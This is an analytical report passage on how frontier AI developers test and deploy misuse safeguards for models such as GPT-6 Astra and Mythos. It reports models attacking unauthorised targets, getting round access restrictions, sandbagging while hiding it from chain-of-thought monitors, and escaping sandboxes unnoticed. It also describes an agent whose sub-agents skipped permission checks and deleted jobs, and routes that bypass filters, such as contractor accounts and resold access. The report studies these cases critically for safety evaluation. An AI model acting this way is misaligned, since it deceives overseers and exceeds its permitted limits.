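The difficulty is reaching enough organisations. Project Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations by early June, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. A small hospital with one overworked administrator is among the organisations that most need the help but are least likely to apply. Anthropic partly addresses this with Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code and suggest patches for a person to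 review. Customers benefit from the stronger model without getting open-ended access to it.

Faster vetting would serve more defenders but also let in more impostors. An impostor who gets through doesn't need a jailbreak, so a vetting mistake can undo months of work on classifiers. Trusted access makes it easier to keep the public safeguards strict, but only if Anthropic can vet people at least as reliably as it screens requests.

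### Pressure to release

A company that has publicly said it is working towards a release as quickly as it can has a reason to conclude that its safeguards are ready. Anthropic said on 2 June that the safeguards didn't yet exist and on 9 June that they were robust enough. It may have been cautious on 2 June because its tests were still finishing, since it was still collecting bug bounty results on 5 June. But it hasn't said which result changed its judgement, or what result would have made it wait for the UK institute to finish.

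Anthropic can reply that it gave up precision, not robustness, for speed. It doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch, and it accepted many false alarms to avoid more misses. This is a reasonable trade for a developer in a hurry, because the people affected first are users, who can complain, rather than victims of misuse.

But the complaints also put pressure on Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic hears from customers annoyed by false alarms, but it may never learn of an attacker the classifier missed. If it adjusts its safeguards mainly in response to complaints, they will tend to loosen. Publishing the miss rate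 alongside each cut in false alarms would show whether this was happening.

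## When a more capable model weakens its safeguards

Anthropic's fallback for Fable 5 relies mainly on classifiers outside the model. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra rely more on the model itself, which has to refuse harmful requests, stay within its instructions and write out reasoning that monitors can check. Safeguards that rely on the model change whenever it does. A more capable model may follow safety rules more reliably but also be harder to monitor and test. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) compares this trade-off to a seesaw.

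Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a monitor misses 10% of these attempts. Its successor makes half as many attempts, but the same monitor misses 30% of them. Undetected attempts therefore rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000 tasks.

### The release of Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra wasn't involved, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that OpenAI's production safeguards were off during the test. A two-week training pause followed, covering some of Astra's training, and OpenAI used it to improve the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. When OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, it also paused internal work with the model where that work didn't yet meet stricter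 security rules. It didn't restart a large training run until 28 August. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks".

A model can meet the Critical threshold either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by carrying out a new kind of attack on one when given only a general goal.

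OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench's 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of them from training. In one case, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

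OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra compromised a version of the browser that lacked some of the public release's protections. It adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside testing company, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold requires success against "many" such systems, so the published evidence doesn't clearly show that Astra met it. Classifying the model as Critical was still the cautious choice, because that label brings stricter requirements.

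OpenAI concluded that its safeguards had to cover two dangers. Malicious users might get Astra to write exploits or carry out attacks, and Astra might take harmful actions nobody had authorised. On 1 September, OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it released the model two days later.

### What a 91.5% refusal rate shows

OpenAI's most prominent figure on misuse is that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59%. The share of attacks that worked therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

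The comparison probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to get past earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. In the same tests, Sol refused 5.8% of high-risk biology prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise them. But a new model may have weaknesses that prompts aimed at its predecessors don't expose.

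Cyber was also Astra's worst result among the five categories tested, although cyber is the only area where OpenAI rates the model Critical. If an attacker tried ten prompts of this difficulty, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 59%.

OpenAI ran these tests without its other safeguards, which should stop some of the attacks that get past the model. If a classifier caught 90% of attacks and its mistakes were unrelated to the model's, 0.85% of attacks would succeed. If the disguises that fooled the model also fooled the classifier, the success rate would stay close to the 8.5% that get past the model alone. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce this overlap, but publishes no estimate of how much remains. It also reports that the monitor that makes the final blocking decision performs about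 as well as it did for GPT-5.5, a less capable model.

Tests of the whole system are more informative. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. One part of this testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, but OpenAI doesn't say how much effort each successful jailbreak took, which an offset comparison would need.

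A refusal rate also doesn't measure what an attacker gains from each success. Astra solved about 2.5 times as many of Irregular's challenges as Sol, while the share of jailbreak prompts that worked fell by a factor of 4.8. If harm were proportional to both, about half as much harm would get past Astra's own refusals as past Sol's. But the challenges that only Astra can solve are probably worth more to an attacker than the rest, and Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol.

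The 91.5% refusal rate therefore shows that one layer improved, but not that the whole system was sufficient. OpenAI did not publish the refusal rate it required, so readers couldn't have told whether it would have delayed the release if Astra had scored 80%.

### Fewer unauthorised actions

On the second danger, OpenAI reports large improvements in Astra's behaviour. In one test, OpenAI gave Sol and Astra extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier target that they had no permission to attack. Sol attacked it in about 55% of runs, and Astra never did. When a work environment displayed a warning or denied access, Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

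OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. These ordinary tasks may be a better guide to everyday use than a test designed to tempt the model. But the monitor relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before and between actions. If the monitor had caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 42% of Astra's, the flags would have fallen by the same amount without any improvement in behaviour. There is no evidence that detection fell that much on these tasks, but OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

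The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found more serious problems when it simulated a difficult hacking test in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions excluded it more explicitly. Clear instructions evidently help a lot, but a model that can break into well-defended systems needs to stay within bounds even when someone forgets to specify them.

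### The decline in monitorability

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Reading the chain of thought is useful because a model's intention may appear there before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of monitoring but warns that it might be fragile.

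Two abilities make monitoring a model's written reasoning less reliable. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning. AISI measures this with mathematics competition problems, rated by how long they would take a person. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems rated at about 31 minutes, while Sol reached that rate only on problems rated at under 4 minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. If the result is sound, Astra can do much more than Sol without leaving any reasoning for a monitor to read.

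The second ability is controlling what the written reasoning contains. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 61% of the time and Sol 16%. These rules are harmless, but the same control could help a model leave out an intention that a monitor is looking for.

In one test, OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI told Astra and another model, Sol, to also hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. On a coding test, the monitor caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

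This weakens some capability results more than others. A model can't fake a working exploit, so sandbagging doesn't undermine the finding that Astra is very capable at hacking. Low scores are less reliable. OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology partly because it scored under the provisional thresholds on four tests, and a model could get the same scores by deliberately underperforming. Nothing suggests that Astra did this, but the monitors now provide weaker evidence that it didn't.

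OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitors. This is an important limit, because a model that can hide something may not be inclined to. But in one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor missed some attacks that it would otherwise have caught.

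Monitors that also saw Astra's actions did far better and caught every attack in that experiment. Astra also failed to hide reasoning it needed to write out. When OpenAI had it secretly work on hard mathematics problems during a coding task, a monitor with full access always noticed. OpenAI infers that the danger may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning. That is reassuring for now, but the range of such tasks grows as models get better at working without written reasoning.

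OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the decline to capability itself. It finds that models with better basic training, measured by how well they predict text, can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as it scales them up.

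### Evidence from later models

After Astra's release, The Stack reported a warning that it was too early to say whether future models would follow the same pattern. There is now more evidence that they do. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had described in *Loss of Oversight* how AI systems might become harder to oversee. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

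凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes one of the tests. AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

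Those figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it made an attempt in all the others, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Refusals therefore prevented many escapes that the monitor would likely have missed. The result doesn't show how often the released model would escape in practice, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

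### When the model suspects a test

Developers judge a model's refusals and its respect for limits by testing it. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the results may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% of samples, and in 51% when it reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

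AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a much higher rate for Mythos 5.2, which considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but does so in 2% of tasks otherwise. If it suspects 96% of tests but hardly any real tasks, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.08% of tests, and the rate in real use will be about 25 times as high. More tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

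A model may suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse, because it may do things in a simulation that it wouldn't do to a real target. AISI raised this possibility about Astra's attacks on simulated targets, but warned that in real incidents, other models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

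OpenAI checked whether suspicion of being tested explained its results. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning did, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is useful evidence that the improvement is real, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that writes down less of its reasoning may suspect a test without writing that down.

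The pattern continued in November. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the new model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. It was also better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### Safeguards that depend less on the model

Test awareness matters less for a separate classifier, which gives the same conversation the same score whether or not the main model suspects a test. The developer can also check the classifier on recorded traffic. But a new model may write different answers, and its internal signals will differ too, so OpenAI retrains its activation classifiers for each model. A classifier that relies on the chain of thought is weakened more, because the main model produces the reasoning that the classifier checks.

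Limits on access depend even less on how the model behaves. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% for vetted users of Daybreak Blue. Sol completed 5% with ordinary access. A user who asks openly for an exploit therefore gets less help from Astra than from its weaker predecessor, as equivalence requires. Like the Fable 5 results, these figures don't show what a user could get by disguising the request. But if Astra's refusals prove weaker than the tests suggest, OpenAI can still tighten its classifiers or restrict more accounts.

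The case for release is therefore stronger on misuse by malicious users than on unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI says it is confident in releasing Astra despite the decline in monitorability because the model's alignment results are better. That reasoning is partly circular, because the decline also makes the alignment results less trustworthy, though an attack on a planted target is visible in the model's actions whatever its reasoning contains. The argument is weakest for subtle misbehaviour such as sandbagging, where a bad action can look like an honest mistake.

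OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour in tests carries over to other situations. The system card doesn't specify the limit, so outsiders couldn't tell how close OpenAI had come to it when GPT-6.2 Astra proved better at evading some monitors.

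## Gaps in coverage and changes after release

The tests of Fable 5 and Astra show how well safeguards work on the requests that pass through them, but not whether every request does. A filter that stops 99% of attacks on the public product can't stop a request that reaches the model by another route or arrives while the filter is off.

### Six routes to the same model

The table lists the main ways an attacker could gain access to a developer's model. The figures are invented and show how many days an attacker would need to gain access and then get past any remaining filters.

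| Route | What the attacker faces | Days to get access | Days to evade filters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | All the filters, and account bans | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Programming interface | The same filters, but software can automate the attempts | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Resold account | The same filters, but a banned account is cheap to replace | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| Vetted access | Identity checks, then few filters | 30 | 0 | 30 |
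| Contractor's job | A job application, then no filters | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Stolen weights | The developer's security, then no filters | 500 | 0 | 500 |

An attacker who can use any of these routes will choose the contractor's job, so evading the safeguards takes 14 days, however long red-teamers need on the public product. Making the filters twice as hard to evade doesn't change this. If the developer instead extends the original filters to contractors, that route takes 74 days, so the attacker will pose as a vetted user, which takes 30.

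Suppose the model's help saves 38 days, the low estimate from Anthropic's crop exercise. A developer that tested only the public product would find that its safeguards delay an attacker by 60 days, more than offsetting the help. But the attacker who takes the contractor's job would still finish 24 days sooner than without the model.

The easiest route to misuse matters less if few attackers can use it. For example, a company hires a limited number of contractors, but anyone can open a public account. To estimate residual risk, a developer would therefore have to weight each route by the number of attackers who could use it. This is difficult for stolen model weights, because very few groups could steal them but anyone could use them if the thief put them online.

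### The contractor gap

Anthropic disclosed a gap in coverage in its *Risk Report* (2026) of 14 August. It had first deployed models with blocking classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers didn't run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where outside workers converse with models and rate their answers. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

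The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests, so reviewers received no alerts that might have revealed the problem. Darth Sahara (2026), writing for a Russian technology site in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, reported that Anthropic discovered it only in April 2026. Red-teaming the classifiers would not have exposed the gap, because nothing was wrong with them. Sending a forbidden request from a contractor's account to check that the system blocked it would have been a much simpler test, and could have exposed the gap.

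Outside vendors vetted the workers, and Anthropic concedes that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers covered by its first biological threshold. It thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Anthropic found no concerning misuse in the remaining 62, according to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The company also reasons that an attacker would need help over many weeks to make real progress towards a weapon.

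If that is right, the review is fairly strong evidence. If Sonnet 5 missed half of all harmful transcripts at random, a project that left ten of them would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping notice. But a single harmful conversation would have escaped half the time, and Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one conversation could be enough for an attacker stuck on one particular step. The review is also weakest for red-teaming jobs, which Anthropic thought were the easiest to infiltrate. A red-teamer's transcripts are supposed to look like an attacker's, so someone who took the job as cover could have been responsible for some of the 378.

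Anthropic's February *Risk Report* rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapon as "very low". After the gap was discovered, Anthropic changed that rating to "low" in August and acknowledged that there might be similar gaps it hadn't found. The original rating was already too favourable when it was published, because the gap was then about nine months old. Mowshowitz now thinks that anyone who claims to have got around the classifiers may well have found a route that avoids them, rather than a jailbreak.

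A fast response does little to limit harm if detection is slow. In April, Anthropic had another failure with contractors, some of whom exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two weeks.

Staff can also end up outside the safeguards without meaning to. Anthropic wasn't logging one employee's AI use when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from the deletions, not from its monitoring. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record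 to confirm this.

Monitoring may cover only a sample of a model's activity. Anthropic's monitor checked 0.2% of some internal traffic in which models used tools. If a harmful episode took 50 exchanges and the monitor sampled each one independently, it would have had only about a 10% chance of checking any of them. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most internal use of agents. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Outside testers are a deliberate exception because they need models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic has asked them to commit to a set of security practices.

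### Resold accounts, copies and stolen weights

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total covers every kind of violation and doesn't show how many banned users came back. Someone who buys access from a reseller doesn't have to pass the identity checks, and can buy again after a ban.

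On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models.

Attackers may not need the strongest models. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), from December 2025 to August 2026, involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic sees more danger in AI helping attackers work faster and more widely at every stage of an attack than in AI-written exploits alone. However, the report covers only cases Anthropic caught, and the public had no Mythos-class model until June 2026.

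Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without any of the filters. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet keep out sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown exploits. Its defences include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which slows any attempt to copy the weights because the file is very large.

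Anthropic expects the task to get harder, partly because attackers have more reason to steal the weights as it tightens customer checks and closes other ways to get unfiltered answers. In the table, stealing the weights takes 500 days, so an attacker would sooner use a contractor's job, which takes 14. If the developer raised every other route above 500 days, theft would become the fastest, so the developer has to strengthen security along with its filters.

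An attacker can also make a partial copy of the model without breaking in, by training another model on many of its answers, which is called distillation. The copy may keep some of the dangerous abilities but none of the safeguards. To hinder this, Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text that Fable 5 writes between its actions. In Anthropic's tests, paraphrasing clearly reduced how much models trained on such transcripts improved at coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls its protection against deliberate bypass "not yet highly robust".

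### What repeated testing found

Safeguards can also change on a route they do cover. The best public evidence comes from *BioTIER*, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers:

- **Catastrophe avoidance** has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. Models should refuse them for almost everyone.
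- **Dual-use research** has 149 prompts that models should answer only for verified scientists.
- **Related biology** has 144 harmless prompts, many of them deliberately close to the boundary, that models should answer for anyone.

Each model gets two scores: the share of the 398 hazardous prompts it refuses and the share of the 144 benign ones it answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous prompts, the most among the 52 models in the original study, but answered only 76.3% of the benign ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the hazardous prompts.

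SecureBio retested four models in July 2026, a few weeks after first testing them, and began regular testing in October. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives the autumn results.

| Model | Between | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May and July | 45.5% to 73.5% | Changed by 2 points at most |
| GPT-5.5 | May and July | 67.2% to 52.3% | Changed by 2 points at most |
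| Grok 4.20 | May and July | 80.2% to 68.0% | Changed by 2 points at most |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May and July | 94.9% to 95.0% | Changed by 2 points at most |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October and 5 November | Steady near 99% | 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October and early November | 88.5% to about 80% | Steady at 97–99% |

Most other models stayed steady in the autumn. SecureBio traces the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to blocking by the system around the model. In May, Gemini's refusals came entirely from the model, but by July a separate layer produced almost all of them. A developer can therefore change how well a model is protected without changing the model or its name.

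The change to Opus 5.5 looks like an improvement. In one week it went from answering about 54 of the benign prompts to about 82, and it still refused nearly all the hazardous ones. Anthropic published no comparable figures when it deliberately loosened Fable 5's biology filters in August. Grok 4.7 went from answering 11.5% of the hazardous prompts to about 20% in a month, so someone asking openly could get roughly 70% more of them answered.

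A launch-day test result can therefore become outdated. Reflection reported in November that its model Beam refused 64.6% of the hazardous prompts, the second-highest share among 13 models. That figure describes Beam's safeguards on the day of the test, and Reflection could strengthen or weaken them the following week. Customers and regulators who rely on such a figure need to know when the test was run and whether anyone has repeated it.

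BioTIER can't detect every change that matters. Each question is a single message without a jailbreak, and the scoring doesn't measure whether the answers are correct.

The benchmark also shows that a high overall refusal rate can hide a gap. One of the most dangerous themes, which SecureBio leaves unnamed for safety, accounted for more than 40% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models answered. At least one of the four answered 83% of the prompts on that theme while refusing about 95% overall. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on the theme.

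### When an equal model is free

Attackers can also use another company's model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total to only 388. *BioTIER* concludes that a leading model's 96% refusal rate matters far less if people can easily get a comparably capable model that refuses 6%.

The conclusion depends on the words "comparably capable". DeepSeek-V3.1 may give a vague or wrong answer where a stronger model would give a useful one, and the benchmark counts both as answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. People disagree about how particular models compare. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, a freely available model, is as capable as Mythos 5. If so, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 do little to limit what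 attackers can do.

If "match" is defined by marginal risk, a developer could drop its safeguards once an equally capable model was freely available. A stronger version of the objection is that even before then, if attackers will have the same abilities in four months anyway, the safeguards only postpone the harm.

Delaying harm can still prevent much of it, because defenders can use the time. Suppose a new model can exploit a flaw found in 1,000 hospitals, and vetted defenders get the model four months before a free model with the same ability comes out. If they fix the flaw in 30% of the remaining hospitals each month, they will protect about 760 in that time. If they fix it in only 5% a month, they will protect about 185. The value of the delay therefore depends mostly on how fast defenders work.

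Defenders have some reason for optimism about cyberattacks. The National Cyber Security Centre said the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A four-month delay gives a hospital enough time to install updates, if it has the staff. The same delay is much less useful against a biological weapon, because governments need far longer to stockpile vaccines or make DNA suppliers screen their orders. It still prevents any attack that would have happened in those months, but defenders can do less to prepare for the next one.

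Each new model also starts a new delay. If a free model matches each strong model four months later, safeguards can't stop abilities from spreading, but they can keep attackers four months behind defenders. That advantage disappears if attackers can use the newest model through a contractor's account or a stolen copy. Anthropic's contractor gap lasted eleven months, nearly three times as long as the lead Epoch AI estimated.

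## Who checks the claim, and what would refute it

Anthropic found its own contractor gap, searched its own records for misuse and decided how far to change its risk rating. Release decisions usually work the same way. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, decided that Astra had reached it, and judged its own safeguards sufficient. Nothing suggests that either company acted in bad faith, but a developer that sets the condition, runs the tests and announces the result can relax the standard at any stage without outsiders noticing.

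Outsiders also lack a common standard. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, how they compare across models, or how they should strengthen as capabilities increase.

### What an outsider would need

An outside tester needs the model without safeguards to measure how much it could help an attacker. The tester also needs the production safeguards, configured exactly as they will be for customers, to measure how much of that help they block. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had access for one week, and OpenAI kept the API's biological filters off the whole time. SecureBio could therefore measure the model's knowledge of biology, but not how much of it those filters would have withheld.

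The developer should also fix the pass mark before anyone runs the test. Otherwise it can call almost any refusal rate a strong result.

Time matters because some weaknesses take days to find. In Anthropic's public challenge of 2025, nobody got past all eight questions until the sixth day. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little time, limited information and limited access to the model.

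Finally, testers must be free to publish what they find. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to assess how well the model could do AI research. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement, so readers can allow for it, but they can't know what an unedited summary would have looked like.

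*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell a brief check from a thorough one. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. The paper argues that even the best current assessments lack features standard in more established industries.

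### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

One recent assessment met several of these conditions. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio describes testing OpenAI's newest flagship model with different safeguards switched on and off. One variant, which SecureBio calls "railfree", had no biological safeguards. Another lacked the outer classifiers, leaving only the model's own refusals. Others had the full production safeguards. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

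The most important result came from a test of how well an AI agent can evade the software that synthetic DNA companies use to check orders for dangerous sequences. The railfree variant scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% that GPT-6 Astra had scored without safeguards. The new model was therefore about as capable as GPT-6 Astra at this task and needed safeguards about as much.

The system refused every request with production safeguards on. With the outer classifiers off, GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%, whereas earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused 100% under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but warns that an attacker could apply the same help to a harmful sequence.

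| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access |
| 30 October | SecureBio reports its preliminary findings to OpenAI |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report to OpenAI |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes its summary |

In the retest, the updated variant refused every request even with the classifiers off. The production system refused every request both before and after the correction, so someone who tested only that system would have seen no change.

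The model's own refusals matter when the classifiers are bypassed or turned off. SecureBio points out that an attacker might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, or OpenAI might switch them off for a trusted user. Suppose attackers make 10,000 requests and get 1% of them past the classifiers. If the model refuses 2.1% of the requests that reach it, about 98 succeed. If it refuses 90%, only 10 succeed. A developer that doesn't test each layer separately could therefore believe it has two working layers when it has only one.

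The retest is weaker evidence than the original finding, because by then OpenAI knew which test the model had failed. A score of 100% on the same benchmark could mean OpenAI had repaired the model's refusals in general, or only for requests of this kind. A new set of tasks that OpenAI hadn't seen would help tell these apart.

SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, and had the updated versions for only the last seven. That was enough time to catch a fall from 100% to 2%, which shows up as soon as anyone runs the right test. It is much less suited to finding a rare universal jailbreak, which might take an expert weeks. If SecureBio had discovered the problem on 12 November, OpenAI would have had only five days to fix it, delay the release or go ahead anyway. OpenAI had not published a minimum refusal rate that would have determined which to do.

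SecureBio needed only four days to report a serious weakness that OpenAI had missed or not yet fixed. This is good evidence that outside testing before release is worthwhile, even on a short schedule.

### Low risk and proven safeguards

An outsider can accept a developer's conclusion without accepting its evidence, as METR did in its October review of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident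 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A risk can be low because a model can't do much harm or because safeguards would stop it. Suppose one in 1,000 attempts at a covert attack would succeed if nobody were watching, and monitoring misses half of those. One attempt in 2,000 then succeeds. If the next model would succeed in one in ten unwatched attempts and the monitoring still misses half, one attempt in 20 succeeds. The risk has risen a hundredfold, although the developer was right to call it low before and the safeguards are no worse.

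Anthropic is also more cautious about its safeguards than about its models. In the Risk Report, it calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. If they did, Anthropic says it would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

On the residual-risk reading of "match", a weak model with weak safeguards passes because only the remaining harm counts. But the developer can't tell from that result whether the same safeguards will be good enough for a stronger model. A developer that says its safeguards are keeping the risk low needs evidence about the safeguards themselves.

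In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report.

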